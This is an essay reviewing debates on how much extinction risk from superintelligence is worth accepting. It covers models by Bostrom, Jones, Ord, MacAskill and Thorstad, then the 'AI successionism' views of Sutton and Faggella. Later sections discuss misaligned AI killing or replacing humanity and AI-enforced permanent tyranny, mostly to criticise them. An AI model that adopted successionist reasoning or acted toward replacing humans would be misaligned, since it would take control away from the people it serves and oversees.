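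Other readers pointed out that the paper never estimates how likely medicine is to extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in life extension would be a good reason to wait longer, but noted that it has been slow so far. Readers also objected that the model treats death as the worst outcome. If a failed launch could leave people alive in permanent servitude, the break-even risk would be lower.

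### How much risk is greater wealth worth?

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts with income instead of lifespan. In its first model, published in a journal in 2024, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction. Jones estimates that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, six times what the average person consumes in a year.

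As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to a year's consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because another year of 10 per cent growth then only just makes up for a 1 per cent chance of losing everything.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with γ, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. People should then use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when the total risk reaches 4 per cent. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start, for either value of γ. Jones says he made up both yearly risks to illustrate the trade-off.

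The difference arises because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. With γ at 2, if life at today's average American income scores 6, life with infinite wealth scores only 7. Ordinary economic growth would provide part of that gain anyway, so even infinite wealth tomorrow would justify a risk of only about 7 per cent.

In his second model the extinction risk comes all at once, and AI may also halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk worth taking if AI raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year.

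| Value of γ | AI makes people richer | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Under Jones's other assumptions, halving the death rate would justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction even if AI made nobody richer. So in the lower two rows, nearly all the willingness to take risks comes from the prospect of living longer. This agrees with Bostrom's model. Someone who expects superintelligence to bring great wealth but no cure for ageing should accept only a small risk, unless the benefit of extra wealth diminishes unusually slowly.

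Jones mentions that it may be best to delay AI while safety work lowers the risk, but he doesn't model this. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends the model to include pauses. A correction in August 2025 showed that, for some parameter values, it is best to pause before using the AI.

### Do people care only about how long they live?

In both models, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of people, because each person's chance of dying is the same either way. Jones acknowledges that many people see the two as very different, and that treating them differently could lower the risk worth taking. If a tenth of humanity died, the rest would carry on. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) explains part of the difference. For people who care about their children, having them can partly make up for their own mortality, but extinction would kill the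 children too.

A reader used this point against Bostrom by imagining a lottery that kills 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. In the simple model, this is no worse than a 97 per cent chance of extinction. Most people would find the lottery monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer it to that chance of extinction, because the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. These differences may explain why the lottery seems horrifying, but they don't answer the objection that his model gives no weight to whether anyone is left.

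In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit, lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected more broadly that a count of healthy years leaves out people's wishes for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom accepted that people have such wishes. He said that concern for children favours waiting, but that many people also have ageing parents, which favours hurrying. He thought AI could make the world easier to understand. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in a separate analysis that he had put off.

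The point about parents and children works for delays, which mainly harm the old, but less well for extinction. A woman who hopes AI will save her father could still refuse a gamble that might kill him, her and her children.

Another reader calculated the effect of a little concern for later generations, supposing that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay before launch grows from eight months to eleven years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19 per cent to 6 per cent. People could still expect to live about 1,000 years. In every case he examined, the launch came at least four years later. Bostrom's case for hurrying therefore depends on people giving almost no weight to what happens after they die.

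It is uncertain how much weight people give to humanity's survival beyond their own lifetimes. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, compared the paper's outlook to that of someone who would kill others to avoid dying, and said that earlier generations who followed it would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. He thinks nearly any politician would be appalled by a future in which everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on comforts for living citizens than on protecting distant generations. Another reader cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the simplest way, did not consider human extinction uniquely bad.

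This evidence suggests that most people care more about the living than about their distant descendants. They may still care whether humanity continues, and a small amount of that concern is enough to change the dates a great deal.

Bostrom told readers that he would not endorse his approach "all-things-considered", and compared it to one group in a "moral parliament" where several theories have a vote. Habryka fairly objected that Bostrom often leaves out this qualification in the paper, for instance when he calls surgery the appropriate comparison for superintelligence.

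### Who could consent on everyone's behalf?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper contains "not a word about consent", which a surgeon would need from a patient. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. If they would refuse, launching advanced AI for their own good would be an extreme form of paternalism.

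Häggström admits that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, because somebody would always refuse. He asks instead for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He also worries that policymakers and the heads of AI companies will treat the calculations as permission to go faster, whatever qualifications come with them.

In the forum discussion, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the risks first. His analysis could inform the choice, whoever makes it. He also expects that the real decision probably won't come from an ideally legitimate process, so it is useful to know which decision to push for. This is a fair defence of calculating the risks, but it leaves open who has the right to act on the results. Finding the odds favourable would not give a company the right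 to risk everyone's life.

A majority vote would be far better than a decision by a few executives, but it isn't consent in the medical sense, since other patients can't vote to operate on someone who refuses. Young children, who would have many years to lose, could not vote. Voters would also need a reasonable idea of the risk, and experts disagree about it enormously.

Waiting also affects people who never agreed to it. A healthy majority could vote for a delay during which millions of sick people died. But those people would die of diseases nobody gave them, whereas a failed launch would kill people who might otherwise have lived for decades. Most legal and moral traditions demand stronger justification for creating a new danger than for failing to remove an old one. That is a reason to require a much lower risk than the break-even figure, even for those who would gain most from a successful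 launch.

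## How does extinction compare with other futures when later generations count?

Counting only people alive today leaves out everyone who would be born later if humanity survived. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit showed how much can depend on these later generations. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a war that kills everyone. Each outcome is clearly worse than the one before. Parfit asked whether the greater difference is between peace and the first war or between the two wars.

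Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill about 7.9 billion, and the second would kill 80 million more than the first. Parfit expected most people to find the difference between peace and the first war greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because people could rebuild civilisation after the first but not after the second. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with eight billion people alive at any time and an average lifespan of 80 years, a hundred trillion people would be born in that time. The second war would prevent all of those lives.

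His answer depends on the survivors recovering. If they had only a 40 per cent chance of rebuilding, the first war would destroy 60 per cent of the expected future, and killing the survivors would destroy the remaining 40 per cent. Baum and colleagues think survivors of a catastrophe are about as likely to recover industry as not. For someone who mainly values an industrial future, the two differences could therefore be about equal.

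### What do most people think?

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to the public. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and extinction. Parfit's smaller catastrophe killed 99 per cent, and the researchers lowered the figure to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. These participants then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and the smaller catastrophe or the one between the smaller catastrophe and extinction.

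Some participants answered one of four other versions of the question. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. The third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences, and the fourth told them that humanity would have a very long and wonderful future unless it died out. The table gives the share in each version who found the step to extinction greater.

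| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Infertility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people's first answer. Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims' deaths and overlook later generations unless something reminds them. The infertility result supports this less strongly, because the difference between Americans' answers to that question and to the basic one could be due to chance.

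The answers to the last version are also harder to interpret than they seem. It promised a wonderful future, but it also stated that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, and that statement alone may have changed some answers.

People who don't think extinction is uniquely bad still think it is bad. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, found that about two-thirds of American and 70 per cent of Chinese participants thought extinction within a century would be a bad outcome. The median American put the chance of this at 5 per cent, but said it would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing extinction became society's highest priority. When Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

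If the public voted on whether to accept the risks of superintelligence, the result could therefore depend on whether the question mentioned later generations.

### Why a little safety could be worth a long delay

Bostrom's case for launching superintelligence fairly soon counts only people alive today. More than twenty years earlier, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he worked out what follows if everyone who could ever live counts equally.

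He first estimated how many future lives a delay in settling space would prevent. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10¹⁰ people, every second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. This seems like an overwhelming reason to settle space quickly.

The stars will last for billions of years, and people can realistically change when humanity settles space only by years or decades. If humanity could use the stars for a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 per cent of that time, which is the same loss, on average, as a 1 per cent chance of extinction. Bostrom therefore concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

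Counting later generations changes the best date for launching superintelligence. In Bostrom's recent model, if the risk from superintelligence starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, an eight-month wait is best for people alive today. On the impersonal view, the main drawback of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. If that background risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and a successful launch would end it, waiting remains worthwhile until the risk from superintelligence falls to just under 1 per cent, which takes about 29 years. If the background risk is 0.3 per cent a year, the best wait is about 19 years.

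### The future as the area under a curve

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord offers a more general way to compare changes to the future. He plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. For a classical utilitarian, that value would be total happiness minus total suffering at that moment. The area under the curve, which equals its average height times its length, is the value of the whole future.

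Suppose humanity has a million years left, and the value of each year rises in a straight line from 1 unit today to 9 units at the end. The average is 5 units a year, so the whole future is worth 5 million units. The table shows how much value different changes would add.

| Change | What happens to the curve | Example | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | It slides to the left | Every stage arrives one year sooner | (9 − 1) × 1 = 8 units |
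| Speed-up | It shrinks sideways | Progress is 1% faster for ever | About (9 − 5) × 1% × 1 million = 40,000 units |
| Gain | It rises by a fixed amount | Every year is better by 0.01 units | 0.01 × 1 million = 10,000 units |
| Enhancement | It stretches upwards | Every year is 1% better | 1% × 5 million = 50,000 units |
| Longer future | It extends to the right | Humanity lasts another 10,000 years at its final level | 9 × 10,000 = 90,000 units |

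An advancement adds so little because it only replaces one year at today's level with one year at the final level. The figures for an advancement and a speed-up assume that humanity's end date is fixed, for example by the Sun. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* points out that economists often treat a burst of progress as a lasting benefit without accounting for how humanity ends. If a technology will destroy humanity whenever people reach a certain stage, faster progress brings the end closer. In the example, the advancement would then lose 1 unit and the speed-up about 50,000, because people would spend less time at every stage. Faster progress could still help if it meant spending less time in danger, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue.

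All these figures assume that humanity survives the near future. If humanity has a 20 per cent chance of dying out first, the expected values fall by a fifth, so the 1 per cent enhancement is worth 40,000 units. Lowering that chance from 20 to 19 per cent is worth 1 per cent of 5 million, or 50,000 units.

Ord also asks whether a change would have happened anyway. If one scientist makes a discovery that another would have made ten years later, the benefit lasts only ten years. The same is true of superintelligence if somebody will eventually build it. Launching it ten years early would then be an advancement worth at most 80 units in the example, far less than a one-point reduction in the risk of extinction.

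The framework leaves out rights and fairness, and it gives a benefit the same weight whenever it comes. Ord defends this equal weighting with evidence that people are roughly indifferent to when someone else receives a benefit. Discounting later lives even slightly would give very different results over a million years.

### Could improving the future matter more than surviving?

An enhancement and a lower risk of extinction both multiply the value of the whole future, so it matters how much room there is to improve each. The philosopher MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, thinks there is more room to improve the future's quality. He writes the expected value of the future as

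chance of survival × value of the future if humanity survives

Survival here means avoiding extinction and anything else that would make the future nearly worthless. The second term is a percentage of the value of the "best feasible future", which is better than all but about one in 10,000 of the futures that could realistically happen.

MacAskill suggests an 80 per cent chance of survival, and a value for surviving futures of 10 per cent of the best possible. The expected value is then 8 per cent. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. The first two rows of the table use his figures, and the others use lower chances of survival and higher values for surviving futures.

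| Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points |
| 50% | 50% | 25 points | 25 points |
| 20% | 50% | 40 points | 10 points |

Improving the quality of the future can add more value than improving the chance of survival whenever that chance is higher than the expected value of the future given survival, measured as a fraction of the best achievable future. In the discussion thread *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill accepts that his argument gets much weaker as the risk of catastrophe rises. Anyone who agrees with MIRI about the danger should therefore put survival first, unless they also expect the future to have very little value even if humanity survives.

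The figure of 10 per cent is the most doubtful part. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily, free from war and needless suffering. Few people would swap it for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of extinction. If this utopia is close to the best possible future, humanity might get nearly that far just by surviving and avoiding obvious mistakes. MacAskill expects the best futures to be far better than this utopia. That is easier to believe if value keeps growing with the number of stars people settle than if it levels off.

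In a supplement written with Philip Trammell, he gives another reason to concentrate on quality. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe and would reach 19 per cent of the best feasible value if it survived. A badly run one has a 38 per cent risk and would reach 1 per cent. Someone who prevents a catastrophe has probably done so in a badly run world, since 38 out of every 40 catastrophes would happen there. The future they save is worth 1.9 per cent of the best feasible value on average, rather than the 10 per cent average across the two worlds. But the example doesn't allow for the possibility that a narrow escape would make people run the world better.

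MacAskill considers the strongest objection to his view to be that, even if there is a lot to gain, people may not know how to gain it. One country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic by itself, but rules for settling space or for the rights of digital minds would probably need international agreement. Some of these questions may also arise only after superintelligence exists, in which case work done today could be irrelevant.

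Reducing the risk of extinction can also make the future worse. In an example from *Beyond Existential Risk*, governments could remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but its authoritarian rule would make every later year 5 per cent worse. If a future with neither extinction nor the world government is worth 100, refusing to form the government gives an expected value of 99, and forming it gives 95. If the risk of extinction were 10 per cent, refusing would give only 90, and the world government would be the better choice. A permanent global authority to stop AI development would raise the same problem if it made the world less free.

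A commenter in the forum thread *Against Maxipok* argues that most lasting changes of this kind would remove over 90 per cent of the future's value, so they would count as existential catastrophes. If so, a policy of minimising existential risk would cover them. It would not cover a permanent loss of 5 per cent, and nobody knows how common such losses would be.

### Futures worse than extinction

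On Ord's curve, value is zero from extinction onward. The curve can also fall below zero, and a future that stays below zero would be worse than extinction.

A lasting tyranny could be on either side of the line. Past dictators have died and their regimes have fallen, but *Beyond Existential Risk* describes how AI could keep a regime in power indefinitely. AI systems enforcing a constitution could copy themselves, store backups in many places and compare themselves with the originals to check that their goals had not changed. A dictator might secure power for only ten years at first, use that time to secure another twenty, and then get AI that made the regime permanent.

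Someone who adds up wellbeing would still prefer this regime to extinction if most people under it had lives worth living, but would prefer extinction if most of their lives were worse than never being born. Someone who values freedom highly might prefer extinction even to a comfortable tyranny, though the people living under it might disagree.

Futures of vast suffering are easier to classify. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a good future 100 and a terrible one −1,000. If 5 per cent of futures without extinction are terrible and the rest are good, survival is worth 95 − 50 = 45 on average. If 10 per cent are terrible, it is worth 90 − 100 = −10. If more than about 9 per cent are terrible, preventing extinction would make things worse on average.

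It wouldn't follow that anyone should cause extinction. MacAskill says his argument doesn't require people to do the most good by any means, and killing everyone would violate nearly every right people have. Even by the same arithmetic, causing extinction would do less good than making a terrible future less likely. Halving the chance of a terrible future from 10 to 5 per cent would raise the average from −10 to 45, while extinction would raise it only to 0.

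On some views, survival would be bad on average even if the chance of a terrible future were far below 9 per cent. Many people think that making a wonderful society ten times larger would make it less than ten times better, but that ten times as many people in agony would be about ten times as bad. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a case in which humanity could reach about 10²² star systems and a single happy solar system would already be close to the best possible outcome. Survival would then be bad on average if the chance that everything within reach would be devoted to misery were more than one in 10²². That seems a better reason to distrust this way of adding up value than to give up on survival.

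MacAskill would give suffering between four and ten times the weight of happiness. But he expects people in the future to miss opportunities for good more often than they create suffering, so he suspects that making good futures better is generally more important. He is far from certain of this.

Baum and colleagues point out that even the present might have negative value overall if animals count, because people slaughtered about 68 billion of them for food in 2012 and many had suffered on factory farms. On this view, it would matter a great deal whether humanity continued factory farming or replaced it with meat grown without animals.

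These possibilities make it more important who controls AI. An AI that obeyed a tyrant would pass a test of whether it did what its user intended. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of a lasting bad regime as high if the United States races to build superintelligence, and on this view that risk could matter as much as the risk of extinction.

### Do people who may never exist count?

Someone who holds the person-affecting view can reject most of these calculations, because on that view extinction doesn't harm people who never exist. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if nobody alive could expect to benefit from settling the stars, extinction would mean that about six billion people lose an average of 40 years each. He thought that would be a very large disaster, but comparable to poverty, hunger and disease.

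However, a strict version of the view would give no reason to prefer a happy far future to a miserable one. Almost any major policy changes who has children together and when, so after a few generations entirely different people are born. The view judges a policy only by whether it makes particular people better or worse off, and the policy does neither for people who would not have existed without it.

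Some philosophers avoid this by saying that there is a reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. On this view, we can object to a future of vast suffering, but the happiness in a good future is no reason to prefer it to extinction. We would also have to worry about any future with a lot of misery, however many happy people it contained.

Most people seem undecided about whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the middle. But people have other reasons to want humanity to continue. In the study by Coleman and colleagues, the reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations and the pain of those who died. The first of these doesn't depend on whether creating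 a happy person makes the world better.

### Can anyone change the far future?

The forum post *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* argues that it is extremely hard to predictably affect the world trillions of years from now. (Longtermists give great weight to the far future.) Preventing extinction is one of the few exceptions, because extinction can't be undone. By this reasoning, people today should mostly concentrate on survival, even if MacAskill is right that most futures fall far short of how good they could be.

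*Beyond Existential Risk* replies that other changes could last as long as extinction once AI can enforce laws forever or groups have divided up the stars. Star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled them first could keep them.

That is possible, but it would take extraordinary reliability. A regime with even a one in 1,000 chance of collapsing each year would almost certainly fall within ten thousand years, whereas extinction would last without anyone maintaining it. A regime that collapsed could still have lasting effects, for example by determining who settled other star systems, but these would be harder to predict.

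### What if the danger never ends?

The calculation in *Astronomical Waste* assumes that humanity will last a very long time if it survives the next danger. Thorstad challenges this in *High risk, low reward*. In his simplest model, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected future is then worth

(1 − r) ÷ r centuries

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, the expected future is only four centuries. Surviving the present century is worth 500 years, counting that century and the four expected after it, so lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth five years of civilisation instead of ten million. Removing the entire 20 per cent risk this century would be worth only one century, because the next century would carry the same risk.

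Faster growth in value doesn't fully rescue the argument. Suppose the second century is worth twice as much as the first, the third is worth three times as much, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 50 times the value of the present century if the risk is 0.2 per cent a century, but only half the value of the present century if the risk is 20 per cent. People who think the risk will always be high have less reason to expect many later generations.

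This also weakens MacAskill's argument. If the expected future is only four centuries long, making all of it 1 per cent better is worth as much as adding four years to it. The interests of people alive today would then make up much more of the total, and the person-affecting and impersonal views would disagree less about how long to wait for superintelligence.

But the result depends on being almost certain that the danger will stay high. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving a billion years. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that Thorstad's model is right and a 1 per cent chance that humanity will last a billion years if it gets through this century. The future would then last at least ten million years on average, and lowering this century's risk by one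 percentage point would add an average of about 100,000 years.

The possibility of lasting safety would add less than the five years in Thorstad's model only if its probability were below one in two million. People can reasonably refuse to let a probability that small decide what they do, but ignoring a chance of one in a hundred would be hard to justify.

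## Is human extinction less bad if AI successors remain?

Most of these calculations treat the future after human extinction as having zero value, whatever the cause. That makes sense for an asteroid, but an AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, and it might do science, settle other stars and run a civilisation for billions of years. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that extinction by AI is fundamentally different because an AI civilisation would replace the human one.

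An AI could also leave the universe worse off than an asteroid would. If an asteroid wiped out humanity, another species on Earth might evolve intelligence, or aliens might eventually settle the nearby stars. An expanding AI that felt nothing could use up the planets those beings would have lived on. It could also create suffering on a vast scale. Pain is useful for guiding behaviour, so an AI that didn't care about suffering might build workers that feel pain.

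### Who welcomes successors, and who doesn't?

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, thinks AI or AI-enhanced humans will inevitably succeed present-day humans. He gives four reasons in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*: no government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He says it is "our choice" whether to be proud of AIs as offspring or horrified by them. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) recommends "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

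Even if all four claims are true, they show only who will end up with power. Sutton accepts that succession could turn out well or badly. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, points out that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because of kinship.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, wants people to build a "worthy successor" to humanity. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, which staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. He thinks people should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have experiences better than any human could imagine.

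Some prominent people have expressed similar views. Google's co-founder Larry Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. In October 2026 Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, notes that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity.

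*Alignment and succession* rejects replacement outright. It imagines an offer to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and more varied than real ones. Someone who loves the forest can't list everything that makes it good, so a replacement could be better on every quality they listed and still lack what they cared about. One commenter objected that plastic was a poor example and described a forest with giant climbable trees, glowing mushrooms and no mosquitoes. The parable is a good warning against maximising a few measurable qualities, but it doesn't show that nothing could be better than humanity.

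Some views fall between these positions. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many who reject AI successors still want our biological species to give way to transformed humans, such as people who have uploaded their minds to computers. Others want AI to take charge without replacing anyone. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would let aligned and well-tested AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Humans could survive under this arrangement, though they would probably be safe but dependent on the AIs.

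### Would the successors experience anything?

Faggella's argument fails if AIs feel nothing, because they would not carry on conscious experience. On most views of what matters, a galaxy full of machines without experiences would be worth little or nothing. One exception is the view that satisfying a preference is good even if nobody feels the satisfaction.

In a survey by Lucius Caviola and Brad Saad, reported in PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, experts put the chance that digital minds are possible in principle at 90 per cent and the chance that someone will create them at 73 per cent. They thought conscious ones were as likely as not to exist by 2050. People who study digital minds may be more inclined than most to believe in them.

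*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that consciousness is probably not rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, yet their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, which suggests that consciousness evolved more than once. But octopuses and humans both have nervous systems made of living cells, so the comparison is weaker evidence that computer chips could be conscious. *Should The Future Be Human?* notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and that existing AIs have nothing like them.

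### Would they pursue anything worthwhile?

In 2018, Paul Christiano asked which misaligned AIs would make good successors. He pointed out that an AI might be able to suffer, and so deserve protection, yet have goals that would be worthless to achieve. He worried that sympathy for AIs would lead people to approve of whatever AIs wanted, especially once companies could design AIs to seem sympathetic.

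Christiano thought comparing AIs to companies was as accurate as comparing them to children. He imagined an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe and maximising its own strange version of profit.

*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that an unaligned AI might enjoy its work, even if it only makes paperclips. Getting a luxury watch can make a person happy, though wanting one is no nobler than wanting a paperclip. AIs that learn from human writing would probably absorb some human ideas about what is valuable. People might not use the universe's resources much better, because they would mostly use them for their own families' comfort. The essay concludes that if the goal is simply as much wellbeing as possible, aligning AI with human preferences may make little difference.

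This is a good reason not to assume that successors would be worthless. But an AI whose goal was to make paperclips would create happy minds only if they helped it do so, while people who valued good lives could create them on purpose. The essay also compares AI successors with the future people would probably create. Successors could match a mediocre human future and still be far worse than one in which people and AI flourish together.

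Greater intelligence might not give AIs better goals. Hendrycks notes that philosophers disagree about which moral code is best, and about whether moral truths exist. Even a sincerely moral AI could be dangerous to people. If its goal were to maximise pleasure, it might decide that humans take up too much space and energy, and replace them with AIs that feel more of it.

Christiano still thought that some misaligned AIs would make good successors. He imagined people simulating the evolution of another intelligent species, testing whether its members were kind, and giving them control of the real world. If every kind civilisation did the same, each would give up its own planet and might receive another. They might all prefer that to a 10 per cent risk of extinction. He called the idea completely insane and didn't expect anyone to try it. The argument supports trusting a species much like ours,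 which today's training methods may not produce.

### Does it matter that people made them?

The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines "mind children". Sutton also thinks of AIs as children, and in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did something wrong. A lab researcher at Faggella's event told Vox that he was "okay" with humans not surviving, because AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them.

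AIs' human origins are a reason to hope that they will share some human values, but people would still need to check whether they do. The comparison with children also counts against letting AIs replace humans, since most parents hope that their children will outlive them but don't expect their children to kill them.

Some people who oppose replacing humans with AI would accept successors as a last resort. *Why I am not a successionist* rejects choosing an AI over our descendants on the grounds that it would be "better", but supports trying to build a worthy one if extinction is almost inevitable. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, argue that humanity has absolute value and deserves protection, but that a successor might preserve some of that value if, for example, an incurable virus were about to kill everyone. Christiano also treated a good successor as a backup plan.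 These arguments are not a reason to accept a higher risk of extinction when people could still avoid it.

### Would the people who died have been wronged?

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, describes a "consensus view" that extinction would be bad at least because of the suffering and unwanted deaths it caused. Even most people who favour human extinction agree. These harms would still count if AI successors built a wonderful civilisation, because it would do nothing for the people they had killed.

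*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* agrees that these deaths would be the main loss. But it says they would not be far worse than billions of people dying of old age over several decades, which will happen anyway without a cure for ageing. That comparison leaves out the difference between killing people and failing to save them.

People could also die out without anyone killing them. Suppose they had fewer and fewer children over several centuries, and were glad to leave the world to AIs they admired. The outcome would be the same as after a massacre, but nobody might have been wronged. Sutton told Patel that any change should be voluntary, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some supporters of succession explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying people. But when the journalist in Slashdot's account asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity,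 he answered that there was nothing "sacred about human DNA".

### How much extinction risk would successors justify?

Suppose flourishing coexistence is worth 1, extinction with nothing left is worth 0, and extinction with AI successors is worth v. Developers can launch a superintelligence now, with a probability x that it replaces humanity, or wait until they can launch it safely. If they wait, there is a 10 per cent chance that war or disease kills everyone first. Waiting is therefore worth 0.9, and launching now is worth

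(1 − x) + xv

Launching now is better if

x < 0.1 ÷ (1 − v)

| View of the successors | v | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|
| Their civilisation contains vast suffering | −1 | 5% |
| Replacement has no value | 0 | 10% |
| Christiano's guess in 2018 | 0.25 | 13% |
| Equally likely to be worth as much as flourishing coexistence or nothing | 0.5 | 20% |
| As valuable as flourishing coexistence | 1 | Any risk |

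Christiano's figure was a very uncertain guess, and he said further thought could move it to zero or to over 90 per cent. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. That means v is above 0.9, which makes any risk worth taking in this example. Faggella's worthy successor would have a v above 1, so he would prefer certain replacement to flourishing coexistence. On the person-affecting view, v is close to 0 however good the successors are, because they don't benefit the people who died.

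Increasing the value assigned to AI successors from 0 to 0.25 raises the acceptable risk by only about three percentage points. The large disagreements are with people who think successors would be nearly as good as flourishing coexistence, or better.

The value of v can also change which end state someone prefers. If a stagnant world without superintelligence is worth 0.2, a person who puts v at 0.1 would prefer stagnation, while one who puts it at 0.5 would prefer that AI replace everyone.

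But a high v doesn't make human extinction better than humans living under the same AIs, because the AIs could leave Earth its sunlight and still have nearly all the Sun's energy for their own civilisation. Someone who admires AI successors therefore has good reason to want them to exist, but hardly any reason to want humans to go extinct.

### Why not wait to find out?

Nobody knows whether AIs would have experiences or worthwhile goals, and handing control to them might be impossible to reverse. Christiano concluded that people should strongly prefer aligned AI even to a misaligned AI that was probably a good successor, because with aligned AI they could think for longer and still hand over control later.

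This argument should persuade even someone who thinks successors might be far better than people. Suppose they are equally likely to be worth 2 or 0. Handing over now is worth 1 on average, the same as flourishing coexistence. If people keep control until they know the answer, they can hand over in the good case and refuse in the bad one, which is worth

½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5

Waiting to hand over to AI is better than doing it now unless waiting carries more than a one-in-three chance of losing everything. The benefit of waiting disappears if no test can ever show whether an AI has experiences, but then a handover at any time would be a gamble on whether the successors have them.

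Humans could also harm AIs by keeping control. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* asks what would happen if human rule caused AIs enormous suffering. PRISM also describes the opposite danger, that people will sacrifice human values for machines that feel nothing. The possibility of AI suffering is a strong reason to study it and treat AIs carefully, but people could do both without giving AIs control of the world.

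### Why these views might spread

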